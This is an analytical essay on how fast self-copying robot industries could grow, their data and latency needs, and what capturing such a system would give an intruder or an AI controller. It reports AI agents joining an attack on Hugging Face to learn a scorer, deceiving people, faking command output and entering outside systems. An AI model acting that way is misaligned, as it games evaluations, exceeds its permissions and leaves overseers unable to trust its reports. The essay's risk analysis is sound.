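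Denain and Rivière imagine a huge rise in demand for robots at the end of 2027, with people still doing the work. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Around 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. One large city could supply that whole workforce, so a shortage of people is unlikely to hold back the first wave of robot factories. Robots that helped to build factories would matter more later, once the work required more people than were available.

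### What yearly doubling takes for granted

Binder's calculation starts from robots and AI that can do all the physical and mental work in production. Industry is still far from this, and most of it is automating slowly. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports a forecast that sales of industrial automation equipment will grow by 3 to 4 per cent in 2026 and by 6 to 7 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. At 7 per cent a year, sales would take about ten years to double.

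Production could still grow rapidly even if robots could not do a few tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move over from the other 19. This is a good argument if workers cooperate, although some would need retraining. A runaway system would not have that pool of workers. Even with everyone's help, production could double only about 4.3 times before it needed more workers.

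The robots must also last. Freitas and Merkle give the growth rate of a population of machines as *b* − *m*, where *b* is the rate at which each machine produces new ones and *m* is the rate at which machines fail. Doubling every year requires *b* − *m* to be 0.69. If robots wore out after a month, as Musk fears Optimus might, *m* would be about 12 a year, and the industry would have to replace its entire stock every month before the number of robots could grow.

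The estimate assumes today's methods, so it probably overstates the doubling time. Factories contain offices, canteens and other things that only people need, and their machines often last for decades. When an economy doubles every year, a cheap machine that lasts two years may be a better buy than an expensive one that lasts thirty. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adjusts for such differences and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

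Some of the improvement comes from returning to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, so it now needs more capital for each unit of output. This has more than halved the maximum growth rate it could reach if labour were free. A steel mill with many workers and little machinery is expensive to run when people do the work, but might be the better choice for an economy with plenty of cheap robots.

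In the model, a planner sends every part where it will add most to growth, but real owners can hoard parts, raise prices or refuse to sell. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips were a plausible bottleneck because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital, and that more factories can compensate for long delays, but he conceded that his tables could miss a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

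The reader has the stronger case for the first few doublings. A component can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of the cost, as with the one-kilogram controller, and extra chip plants compensate for a delay only if somebody starts building them early enough.

Reinvestment raises a simpler problem. Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Someone replied that rivals could spend all their output on an arms race, or on remaking the world to suit an ideology. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 80 per cent a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so reinvesting at such rates would be an enormous change in behaviour. A runaway system would not need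 to satisfy consumers, but it would have to control enough of the economy to decide where the output went.

Economists also object that returns diminish. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, forecasts of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge". If output is

*Y* = *BK*^*α*

where *B* is a constant, then growth continues at a steady rate only if *α* is exactly 1. If it is slightly less, each new machine adds a little less than the one before, and growth gradually slows.

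Binder's model assumes exactly constant returns (*α* = 1), so a second steelworks with the same inputs always produces as much as the first. If *α* is slightly lower, growth slows only gradually. At 0.9, the growth rate halves after ten doublings, when the economy is already a thousand times larger. At 0.7, it falls to an eighth over the same ten doublings. The objection is decisive against endless growth but much weaker against the first few doublings, unless returns diminish sharply, which would most likely happen because ores and fuels became scarcer.

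None of this shows whether anyone will build such an economy. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Binder accepts part of this in his technical series, where he writes that economists may be right to expect slow growth if full automation never happens. His work is best read as an account of what would follow if it did.

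### Flies, rats and smaller machines

Some researchers expect doubling times to fall from a year to weeks or days. One reason is that manufacturers learn from experience. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The estimates are about three doublings for the whole economy, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and up to 10 for some chemicals. The only estimate for robots, one doubling, came from an investment firm that gave no raw data.

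Forethought reasons that if a robot costs half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so the stock grows twice as fast. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. All later doublings together take at most another nine months, however many there are.

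An infinite number of doublings in six years is impossible, so the learning curve must stop holding at some point. In Forethought's calculations, the doubling time falls to a few hours in the middle case and to less than a second in the most aggressive one before the Earth runs out of room for robots. Learning curves also describe cost rather than time, so a robot can become much cheaper while the factory that makes it still takes six months to build.

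Part 3 of Binder's series gives a formula for the effect of such delays. If each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital starts work after a delay of *L* years, the growth rate is

*g* = *ae*^(−*gL*)

With a six-month delay and *a* at 0.8, meaning that each tonne of machinery makes 0.8 tonnes of new machinery a year, capital doubles every 14 months. Raising *a* to 10, a more than twelvefold increase, shortens the doubling time only to about three months. To double every week with the same delay, each tonne would have to make more than two billion tonnes a year. Weekly doubling therefore requires new factories to start work within days or weeks.

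Smaller machines could shorten both the work and the delay. In *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman proposed an automated machine shop that could copy itself and earn money by making parts for customers. In a comment on Part 3, he argued that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, though he noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. He estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. An industry of such small machines would also have to make full-sized ones before it could build a house.

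Freitas and Merkle's survey supports the direction of this argument but suggests a smaller gain in speed. They found that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass across various designs. A machine a fifth as long has 1/125 of the mass, so it would copy itself about 3.3 times faster. They concluded that replicators a metre or more across would probably take months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanoscale manufacturing. The evidence is thin because it includes designs that nobody built. One 443-ton design had a copying time of 54 years, and the one-year figure for NASA's lunar factory was only an assumption.

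Animals are the best evidence that much faster copying is physically possible. Forethought points out that a fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days at 29 °C and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, a population of flies can double in about a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double their numbers in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

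The comparison shows that a complicated object with a brain and moving parts can multiply very fast, but not that a machine that can do the work of an industry could multiply as fast. Flies and rats eat food that other living things have already made, so neither could multiply from soil and sunlight. They are more like the nanofactory that assembles ready-made blocks than the one that makes the blocks. Forethought concedes that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy, and that nobody can program a fly like a computer.

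A fly also avoids the problem of delay in a way that would be hard to copy in a factory. It lays tiny eggs, and each larva does nearly all of its own growing, whereas a conventional robot factory has to make full-sized robots. An industry that worked like flies would need small seeds that could feed and enlarge themselves, which is much closer to a free-range replicator than to any existing machine.

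Animal populations also don't grow at their fastest rate for long. A pair of flies weighing two milligrams in total would need only 69 doublings, or about ten weeks at one a day, to outweigh everything people have built. Flies have existed for millions of years without doing this, because they run out of food and other animals eat them.

Energy also limits how fast the industry could grow, because solar panels cannot multiply faster than they collect the energy needed to make more panels. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a solar-powered version of today's industry would have an energy payback time of 1.6 years, which would allow a doubling every 1.1 years at best. Binder thinks thin, short-lived panels could cut this to between ten days and a month. His design relies on technology that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and he leaves open whether robots and chips could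 keep up.

### Counting the doublings

To grow from mass *m* to mass *M*, a stock of machines needs log₂(*M* / *m*) doublings.

Elhacham and colleagues estimate that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. A 100-tonne seed like NASA's would need 33 doublings to match that weight. An intruder starting with a million tonnes of machinery, equal to 40,000 excavators of 25 tonnes each, would need 20. The table also gives the time to match a city of a million people, which weighs about 140 million tonnes.

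| Growth | Doublings | At one a year | At one a month | At one a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 tonnes to the mass of the city | 20 | 20 years | 1 year 8 months | 4½ months |
| From 100 tonnes to all human-made mass | 33 | 33 years | 2 years 9 months | 7½ months |
| From a million tonnes to the mass of the city | 7 | 7 years | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| From a million tonnes to all human-made mass | 20 | 20 years | 1 year 8 months | 4½ months |

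Starting with ten thousand times as much machinery saves only 13 doublings. The speed of doubling matters far more, and the evidence on it is uneven. Doubling once a year is a reasonable estimate for a complete industry with full automation, the right mix of plants and heavy reinvestment. Doubling once a month would require much smaller machines or a very different way of building. The case for weekly doubling comes mainly from animals and designs on paper.

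The yearly rate also doesn't apply to every starting point in the table. Binder's model assumes that an industry can be any size and still be equally efficient. Real furnaces and chip plants don't scale down this way, and a 100-tonne industry could not include one of each. A million tonnes of captured excavators would not double at all, because excavators cannot build more excavators.

If a 100-tonne seed did double every year, it would weigh about 100,000 tonnes after a decade, roughly as much as a large aircraft carrier. It would take another 23 years to match the weight of everything people have built.

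## Instructions and data: what the machines must be told

Machines that multiply also need instructions (premise 4). A growing system might therefore run out of bandwidth, the rate at which its communication links can carry data. How soon depends on which data it has to carry:

- the plan, which describes what to build;
- commands, which tell each machine how to move from one moment to the next;
- sensor reports, such as camera pictures, which travel back from the machines.

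A machine may need to receive its plan only once, but a person steering a digger remotely must send commands and receive pictures for as long as it digs. Premise 2 covers deliveries of concrete and steel.

### Machines with and without a plan

In a broadcast architecture, machines hold no plan and act only on instructions from outside. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that stores the plan, works out each step and transmits it to the machines. In one of their molecular designs, the instructions arrive through the surrounding fluid as 10 million pressure pulses a second, and the same pulses power the machines.

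The inside of a living cell works similarly. The DNA stays in the nucleus, and messenger molecules carry its instructions to as many as 10 million ribosomes, which build the proteins. Blocking the messengers stops production. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment that cut the output of one protein by 98 per cent this way. But the cell as a whole carries its own plan, as von Neumann's machine did.

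Freitas and Merkle see three advantages in broadcasting instructions. The machine to be copied is smaller and simpler, its operator can quickly switch it to a new product, and it cannot act alone, so it stops when the signal stops.

A machine with its own plan can keep working without a signal. In return, it needs memory, a computer to interpret the plan, and a way to copy the plan for its offspring without errors. Copying is the easiest of these for a digital machine. A one-gigabyte plan has 8 billion bits, and if each bit has a chance *ε* of changing during copying, the chance of a perfect copy is

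(1 − *ε*)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ *e*^(−8 × 10⁹ × *ε*)

If *ε* is one in 10 billion, about 45 per cent of copies are perfect. After ten generations of copying, only about one in 3,000 lines of descent still has a perfect plan. But a machine can check each block of data against a short code calculated from the original and copy any damaged block again. Undetected errors are then too rare to matter.

Pure broadcasting suits identical machines doing identical work. Freitas and Merkle compare it to the Connection Machine, a computer in which one complex processor sent the same instructions to many simple ones. But on a building site every machine stands in a different place, so if 100 diggers all receive the order to turn left and lower the bucket, most will dig in the wrong spot.

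A construction system would have to send each machine its own commands, or give each machine enough computing power to work out its own movements from a shared plan. Sending separate commands increases data traffic, and adding onboard computers makes the machines harder to copy.

### How much data a million machines need

Broadcasting a one-gigabyte plan takes the same capacity for ten machines as for a million. Over a slow channel of one megabit a second, the broadcast takes a little over two hours. The transmitter can then repeat the file for any machine that missed part of it.

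Remote driving requires a separate data stream for each machine. At an assumed 5 megabits a second per stream, ten machines need 50 megabits a second and a million need 5 terabits (5 million megabits) a second.

This assumed data rate is realistic for pictures but too high for commands. The network equipment maker Ericsson (2026) expects mobile robots to upload several megabits a second, while their control commands often take less than one (*Mobility Report*, June edition). A drone that flies itself needs about 0.1 megabits a second for commands. Mobile-network standards in iTecSpec's *7 Performance requirements* allow 2 megabits a second for video that helps a pilot steer a drone within sight, and 4 for one out of sight.

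The table applies these rates to the 17,500 printers in the one-year city rebuild and to a million machines. The last row assumes each machine reports its work once a minute in a one-kilobyte message, about half a page of text.

| Data | Each machine, megabits a second | 17,500 machines, gigabits a second | A million machines, gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video, all the time | 5 | 87.5 | 5,000 |
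| Commands to a robot, upper end | 1 | 17.5 | 1,000 |
| Commands to a drone | 0.1 | 1.75 | 100 |
| Live video, 1 per cent of the time | 0.05 on average | 0.9 | 50 |
| A short report every minute | 0.00013 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Ericsson (2026) reported that the world's mobile networks carried more than 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about 700 terabits a second. Sending a million machines a separate copy of the plan would add as much data as these networks carry in 12 seconds.

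Video is a heavier burden because the machines would upload it, and mobile networks handle uploads less well than downloads. Uploads typically make up only about 10 per cent of mobile traffic, or about 70 terabits a second worldwide. A million machines sending video would add 7 per cent to that, and 14 million would double it.

Ericsson's total grew by 22 per cent in a year. If uploads kept growing at that rate and the machines doubled every year from a starting stock of a million, their video would match all other uploads in a little over five years. If the machines doubled every month, it would take less than four months. These figures are based on the average traffic networks carry, not the most they could carry, so there is some spare capacity, but a few more doublings would use it up.

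The problem would appear much sooner in a single city. At the world average, a million people upload about 8.5 gigabits a second over mobile networks. If all 17,500 printers sent live video, they would upload ten times as much. A city probably has more capacity than the average suggests, since Ericsson says demand in dense urban areas can be up to 1,000 times that in rural ones. The operators could also use cables and local Wi-Fi, because most of the video doesn't need to leave the site.

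Satellites have the same weakness, because most of Starlink's capacity is for downloads. Starlink's *Progress 2025* (2025) reports that the company's launches that year added more than 270 terabits a second of capacity, and the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog (2026) reports that its network passed 10,000 satellites in February 2026. Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026) gives the new V3 satellite an upload capacity of 160 gigabits a second, about 22 times that of the previous model, which implies about 7 gigabits a second for the older satellite.

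Video from the 17,500 printers would fill the upload capacity of 12 older satellites, and all 12 would have to be serving the same city. One V3 satellite could carry all of it and still have capacity left. The first V3s went into orbit on 28 September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*).

A typical Starlink terminal uploads a little over 30 megabits a second, enough for six machines. A million machines would need about 170,000 terminals, roughly what Starlink says it can make in a week. If the machines were too spread out to share, making a terminal for each would take about six weeks. Either way, the terminals would be bought from outside, not built by the machines.

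Bandwidth is a serious limit on remote-controlled machines but a weak one on machines that can see for themselves and call for help only when they are stuck. Ericsson expects self-driving cars to need live video for remote assistance during less than 1 per cent of their operating time. At that rate, a million building machines would need about 50 gigabits a second. If they sent only short written reports, they would need less than one gigabit a second in total.

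### What cannot wait for a distant computer

A data link with plenty of capacity can still be too slow to control a robot. A robot pushing a part into place needs a new command about every 33 milliseconds, according to *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a computer more than 3,300 kilometres away could not receive the robot's data and return a command within that time, even if it calculated instantly.

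A signal takes about 200 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world by fibre and back. A tool moving at one metre a second covers 20 centimetres in that time, enough for an excavator's bucket to break through a water pipe. Starlink's median delay is about 26 milliseconds, which leaves the computer only 7 milliseconds of a 33-millisecond limit to choose the next movement.

Many other decisions can wait. The table combines published figures with rough estimates for balance, choosing jobs and sending designs.

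| Task | Delay it can tolerate | Where the computer can be |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a robot balanced or a motor in position | A few milliseconds | In the machine |
| Adjust force while parts are touching | About 33 milliseconds | In the machine or very close to it |
| Help a stuck vehicle by live video | Less than 100 milliseconds | In the same region |
| Supply the next short series of movements | About half a second | On the site |
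| Choose the next job | Seconds to minutes | Anywhere |
| Send a new building design | Hours | Anywhere |

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Jung and colleagues found that one older model, which generates each command piece by piece, took 210 milliseconds per command on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. That is fewer than five commands a second, but the robot needs about 30.

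Newer models produce a "chunk" of commands at once. The four that Jung and colleagues tested produce 8 to 16 commands per chunk. At 30 commands a second, a chunk of 16 lasts about half a second, and the computer can work out the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

The disadvantage is that the robot acts on an old picture. Jung and colleagues define the age of the picture as

*s* = *t*(execute) − *t*(capture)

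where *t*(capture) is the time at which the camera took it and *t*(execute) is the time at which the robot makes the resulting movement. If somebody moves a block in between, the robot reaches for the place where it used to be. In 43,200 simulated trials, starting the next calculation earlier made robots up to 3.9 times as fast but reduced their success rate by up to 56 percentage points. The worst losses and the largest gains in speed did not necessarily come from the same model.

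Speed also depends heavily on the hardware. The four models took 117 to 396 milliseconds per chunk on the RTX 4090, but 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a robot to carry. With the slowest model on the Orin, the robot would finish its half-second of movements and then stand still for about two seconds.

One solution is to put a better computer nearby. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, found that a server on the factory floor could respond up to three times as fast as a robot's onboard computer, even including the Wi-Fi delay. Their server, which had four graphics processors and ran eight different models, could serve up to 64 robots while meeting 98 per cent of its deadlines.

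Another solution divides the work between a distant computer and the robot. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the robot chooses its movement at time *t* by calculating

*a*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋ₖ, *v*(*o*ₜ))

The distant computer supplies *h*ₜ₋ₖ, a summary of the task based on a picture that is *k* time steps old. The robot processes its own current picture, *o*ₜ, with a small vision program, *v*, and a second program, *g*, combines the result with the summary. This works if the information in the summary changes slowly. A beam will still belong on top of two columns a second later, but the robot's hand will have moved.

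A robot that receives all its movements in chunks is still close to a broadcast architecture. If the link fails, the robot has about half a second of movements left. A robot with the whole model on board could finish the job, and perhaps start the next one if it also had the plan.

### The computer a robot carries

The Jetson AGX Orin that Jung and colleagues used in their tests has 64 gigabytes of memory and uses 15 to 60 watts. The newer Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes and uses 70 to 130 watts. According to Adamopoulos and colleagues, a typical vision-language-action model has between 1 and 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes up about 10 gigabytes.

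A one-gigabyte building plan is therefore a small addition to what such a robot already carries. This undermines one of the advantages Freitas and Merkle give for leaving the plan out. Doing so greatly reduces the memory of a molecular assembler, which has only a tiny computer, but it makes almost no difference to a construction robot because the robot needs a large computer just to see.

The robot's software is also much easier to copy than its hardware. A parent could send its offspring a 10-gigabyte model in 80 seconds over a link of one gigabit a second, but the offspring would still need a chip to run it, and a chip can't be sent over a link.

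Robots that share computers need fewer of these chips. If one graphics processor can serve 16 robots, as in the factory-floor experiment, 17,500 robots need about 1,100 processors and a million need 62,500. The robots would also be lighter, cheaper and able to run longer between charges, since running a model on board can cut battery life by up to 45 per cent. But every robot would still need cameras, a radio and electronics for its motors, and every new site would need its own servers.

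Better software can also reduce the computing power a robot needs. According to *EagleVLA* (2026), a leading model takes about 1.4 seconds to respond on a Jetson Orin. The paper's method runs the large part of the model, which interprets the scene, only once for every several runs of the smaller part, which produces movements. This raised the control frequency on that computer to 14.7 times that of a basic version. If such improvements continue, cruder chips might one day be good enough for building work, which would make premise 1 a little easier to satisfy.

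### Many machines on one site

Each machine needs instructions that don't conflict with those of the others. Among 17,500 machines, 153 million pairs could in principle collide. Nearly all of these pairs are far apart, so each machine has to track only a few neighbours. If each tracks six, there are 52,500 pairs to check.

Assigning jobs becomes easier in the same way. The standard exact method for matching *n* machines with *n* jobs takes roughly *n*³ steps. For 17,500 machines that is about 5 trillion steps, which might take one ordinary processor an hour, and by then some of the machines would have broken down or fallen behind. Dividing the city into 175 districts of 100 machines each reduces the total to 175 million steps, which takes less than a second. The assignments are slightly worse, because a machine near a boundary cannot take a closer job on the other side.

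Freitas and Merkle note that local control handles growth and damage better than central control. They would probably still prefer central control for artificial replicators, because it is safer. A fast-growing system would be under pressure to use local control instead.

Coordination also takes time away from building. *SMAC* (2020) simulated inchworm robots that exchanged information with each other and with "smart blocks" in the structure. A single robot spent almost all its time carrying and placing blocks. When several worked together, they spent much more time waiting and receiving updates. Some began to specialise in particular tasks without being programmed to.

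The staircases in Smith and colleagues' simulation are another example. Each robot has its own, and sharing them would save blocks but could create queues. If a robot needs 20 minutes to fetch and place a load, including one minute on a staircase that holds one robot at a time, the staircase can serve at most 20 robots, and any more would only lengthen the queue.

The robots also need a shared map that changes as they build, because every new wall is an obstacle. *CAST* (2026) describes construction robots that put up two columns and nail a beam across the top. One robot can hold a part while another nails it. After each part is in place, the software reads measurements of how the robots actually moved, adds the new part to the map as an obstacle and plans the next movement.

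However, the software assumes that each new column is standing where the plan put it. That is reasonable for two columns, but on a large site small errors add up. If robots position each block against the one before, and each placement has an independent random error of typical size *σ*, the typical error after *n* blocks is

*σ* × √*n*

With a random error of 2 millimetres per block, a row of 400 blocks would typically end 40 millimetres out of place. A constant error is worse because it never cancels out. If every block is half a millimetre too long, the same row ends 200 millimetres out.

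Interlocking blocks like MIT's help with the random errors but not with blocks that are all slightly too long. The usual remedy is to measure from fixed points instead of from the last block. NASA's lunar factory would have had a network of radio transponders for this, and surveyors measure from fixed points on ordinary construction sites.

The fixed points must also agree with one another. Suppose two groups of robots build towards each other from opposite ends of a street, and one group's map is rotated by a tenth of a degree. After 100 metres, its wall will be 17 centimetres off line. Even if both groups followed the same plan perfectly and every message arrived on time, somebody or something would have to notice the gap and decide which wall to take down.

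## Losing control: what a compromise gives and what it does not

If two groups of robots build walls that miss each other by 17 centimetres, they are poorly coordinated, but their operator can still order one group to take its wall down. After a compromise, the order may not reach the robots, or they may keep building despite it. Premise 5 adds that whoever or whatever took control keeps it while the system grows.

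### An intruder, an AI controller and an order with no end

An intruder is a person or group with a purpose of their own, such as extortion or sabotage. Operators cut off intruders' access when they find them, so intruders often hide until they are ready to act. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's computer emergency team, describes intruders who spent a long time inside the network of a large heat and power plant before they tried to destroy its data. Once intruders act, the operator usually knows there is someone to remove.

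An AI controller already has permission to run the machines, so there may be no break-in to discover. It may only be trying to finish a job, but in a way its operators would have forbidden. Restoring it from a backup may not help, because the backup is the same model and could do the same thing again.

The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during tests, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic (2026) reported four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. The published accounts describe effects on computers only, and OT-ISAC's *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), a bulletin for industrial operators, states that the Hugging Face case was not an industrial-control incident.

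The agents' motives were narrow. They most often joined the Hugging Face attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish hard tasks, but knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. A construction controller with the same habits would be more likely to order too many machines than to seek long-term power.

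An AI controller might still be hard to catch. Greenblatt reports that an agent had deliberately faked command output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts under investigation, although the fakes the investigators saw were obvious tests. The controller would write most of a building site's records, so its operators would need another source of information, such as a person who counts the machines on site.

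An instruction with no stopping condition requires neither malice nor a fault. Suppose a manager tells a self-copying system to keep one spare machine for every ten it owns. With 1,000 working machines, it builds 100 spares, then ten spares for the spares, then one more. If *W* is the number of working machines and *r* the number of spares for each machine owned, the total is about

*W* / (1 − *r*)

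so it stops at about 1,111 machines when *r* is 0.1 and at 2,000 when *r* is 0.5. If the manager asks for one spare for every machine, each spare needs a spare of its own and the system never stops. The manager probably meant one spare for each working machine.

Every command in this example is properly authorised, so no security alarm sounds, and the extra machines appear in the stock list under "spares". The mistake lasts until somebody reads the list and cancels the instruction. If the machines still accept instructions, this is the easiest kind of compromise to end, because nothing resists the cancellation. Forethought imagines two ways of telling self-copying machines when to stop copying: an instinct that makes them switch to other work under certain conditions, or instructions from outside.

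### What each layer of the system is worth

A construction system has several layers that somebody could capture. Each gives the captor different powers and leaves the captor dependent on different people.

| What the captor controls | What the captor can do | Whose help the captor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Put material in the wrong place, damage things nearby, stop work | The crew that loads, cleans and repairs it |
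| The fleet's update or command service | Give every machine a new plan at once | Lorry drivers, mechanics and network operators |
| The design files | Change or weaken whatever the machines build next | Engineers and suppliers who work from the files |
| The factory that makes the machines | Choose the software in each new machine and where it goes | Component makers, factory staff and the power company |
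| The ordering of materials and power | Send deliveries to any site | Suppliers, hauliers, banks and grid operators |

Taking over a whole fleet may be little harder than taking over one machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports a flaw that could give an attacker complete control of two humanoid and two four-legged models made by Unitree, a Chinese company. The researchers who found it warned that an infected robot could take over others nearby without human help. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain full control of a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The Hacker News could not confirm that any software release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

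An infection of this kind could spread much faster than any factory could build robots. If it started in one robot out of 10,000 and doubled every hour, it would reach all of them in about 14 hours, but the number of robots would stay the same. Much of the fear of runaway machines may come from confusing the spread of software through existing machines with the manufacture of new ones.

The captured fleet would also start to shrink. In the city rebuild, each of 17,500 printers broke down once a month on average. If the breakdowns come at random and the mechanics stay at home, the number still working after *t* months is

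17,500 × *e*^(−*t*)

Half the printers would have stopped after three weeks, and about 870 would still be running after three months. This estimate is too pessimistic if the captor's robots can clear blocked hoses, which cause some of the breakdowns, but someone would still have to replace the pumps.

Altered design files can remain after the intruder loses access. An operator might remove the intruder from every printer and then build the next hundred houses from a file with the reinforcement missing. But having design files doesn't give an intruder the means to make anything. Someone who steals the complete drawings of a chip plant still needs the plant to make chips.

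A captured robot factory looks more promising because it produces machines. At its stated pace, UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou would make 48 humanoids in an eight-hour day. If such a plant stocked ten days' worth of parts and the staff noticed nothing, a captor could get 480 robots out of it. Making more would require other companies to deliver more motors and gears.

The ordering system is therefore probably the most useful layer to a captor who wants growth, because it lets the captor use other people's mines, kilns and lorries without breaking into them. The suppliers cooperate because the orders look normal, but money limits how long they will do so. At an assumed $150 a tonne, the cement for the complete city rebuild would cost about $3.5 million a day. On 30-day credit, the captor could run up a debt of roughly $100 million before the first bill fell due, provided no supplier had set a credit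 limit or asked why a builder suddenly wanted the output of several large cement plants.

A captor with access to the company's bank account could continue for longer. Electricity is similar. The grid operator supplies a site because it has a customer there, and it can disconnect the site.

### Why a fleet does not bring the mines with it

A fleet's command service controls the machines in that fleet. Other companies run the copper mine, the chip plant and the power station, with their own control systems and staff. Someone who captures the printers has no more authority over the chip plant than any other customer has.

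Suppose that growth depends on 20 separate organisations, and that a very capable intruder has a 90 per cent chance of capturing each one and keeping it in production. If the chances are independent, the intruder's chance of succeeding with all 20 is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With 50 organisations, it is about half a per cent.

Assuming independence makes the intruder's task look too hard. Companies buy the same equipment and make the same mistakes in setting it up, so a way into one may also work on dozens of others. The Polish intruders hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and the large heat and power plant on a single day. However, the assumed 90 per cent is too favourable to the intruder, because keeping a plant in production is far harder than getting into it.

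### What attackers have done to real plants

Attackers have caused physical damage. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It destroyed equipment at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site, while the operators saw false sensor readings.

Such cases remain fairly rare. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 publicly recorded attacks with physical effects on heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter's *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* reports that most involved ransomware, which criminals use to disable computers and demand payment. Waterfall sells industrial security products, and its count includes only attacks that became public.

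The report also states that attacks by governments and political activists doubled, but Dale Peterson's *Number of Cyber Incidents With a Physical Impact Down in 2025* (2026) points out that they rose from 7 to 14. Attacks by governments fell from 6 to 3, while those by activists rose from 1 to 11. Peterson considers percentages useless for numbers this small.

Much can keep working after a serious compromise, as the Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 showed. Intruders damaged the controllers that connect wind and solar farms to the grid company. The company lost remote control of the farms, but they kept producing electricity. At a large heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, security software blocked the destructive program.

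Intruders had more success at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and the heating stayed on. It took more than three months to find out how the intruders had got in.

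Recovery took much longer at Jaguar Land Rover, the British car maker. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that production stopped for five weeks from 1 September 2025 and that analysts put the cost at £1.9 billion and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025) reports that the company's British plants together normally made about 1,000 vehicles a day and that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations.

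Jaguar Land Rover caused part of the stoppage. Insurance Times' *‘Our retail and production activities have been severely disrupted,’ says statement* (2025) quotes the company's account of "proactively shutting down our systems" to limit the damage. A car factory evidently needs its ordering and payment systems nearly as much as its robots. More than three weeks after the attack, the company's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) still described work on invoices, late payments to suppliers and the distribution of parts.

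The five weeks are the time a company needed to start again, not the time people would need to stop a runaway system. The company had switched its systems off by the day after production stopped.

In all these cases the attackers broke, hid or stopped something, but none of them made a plant produce goods for them. One failure in the right place is enough to stop a factory, whereas running it requires thousands of things to go right every day, including some that only the staff know about. These cases are therefore good evidence that outsiders can halt or damage industrial systems, but almost no evidence that they could run one.

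AI could narrow that gap by supplying the missing expertise. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports on tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory, using real equipment that no working plant depended on. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, moved equipment, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

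Criminals have already tried something similar outside the laboratory. In January 2026, intruders used commercial AI tools against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and the AI picked out an industrial management system as a valuable target. The security company Dragos, cited in VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, found no evidence that the intruders reached the controls.

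### Whether new machines inherit the compromise

A compromise of a self-copying system matters much more if new machines inherit it, which depends on where they get their software. If each parent copies its own software into its offspring, the compromise passes from one generation to the next without further effort by the captor. If a central service loads the software, every new machine starts out compromised while the captor controls the service, but machines loaded after the operator cleans it are clean. In a broadcast architecture, machines store no plan, so they inherit little beyond the settings that determine whose instructions they follow.

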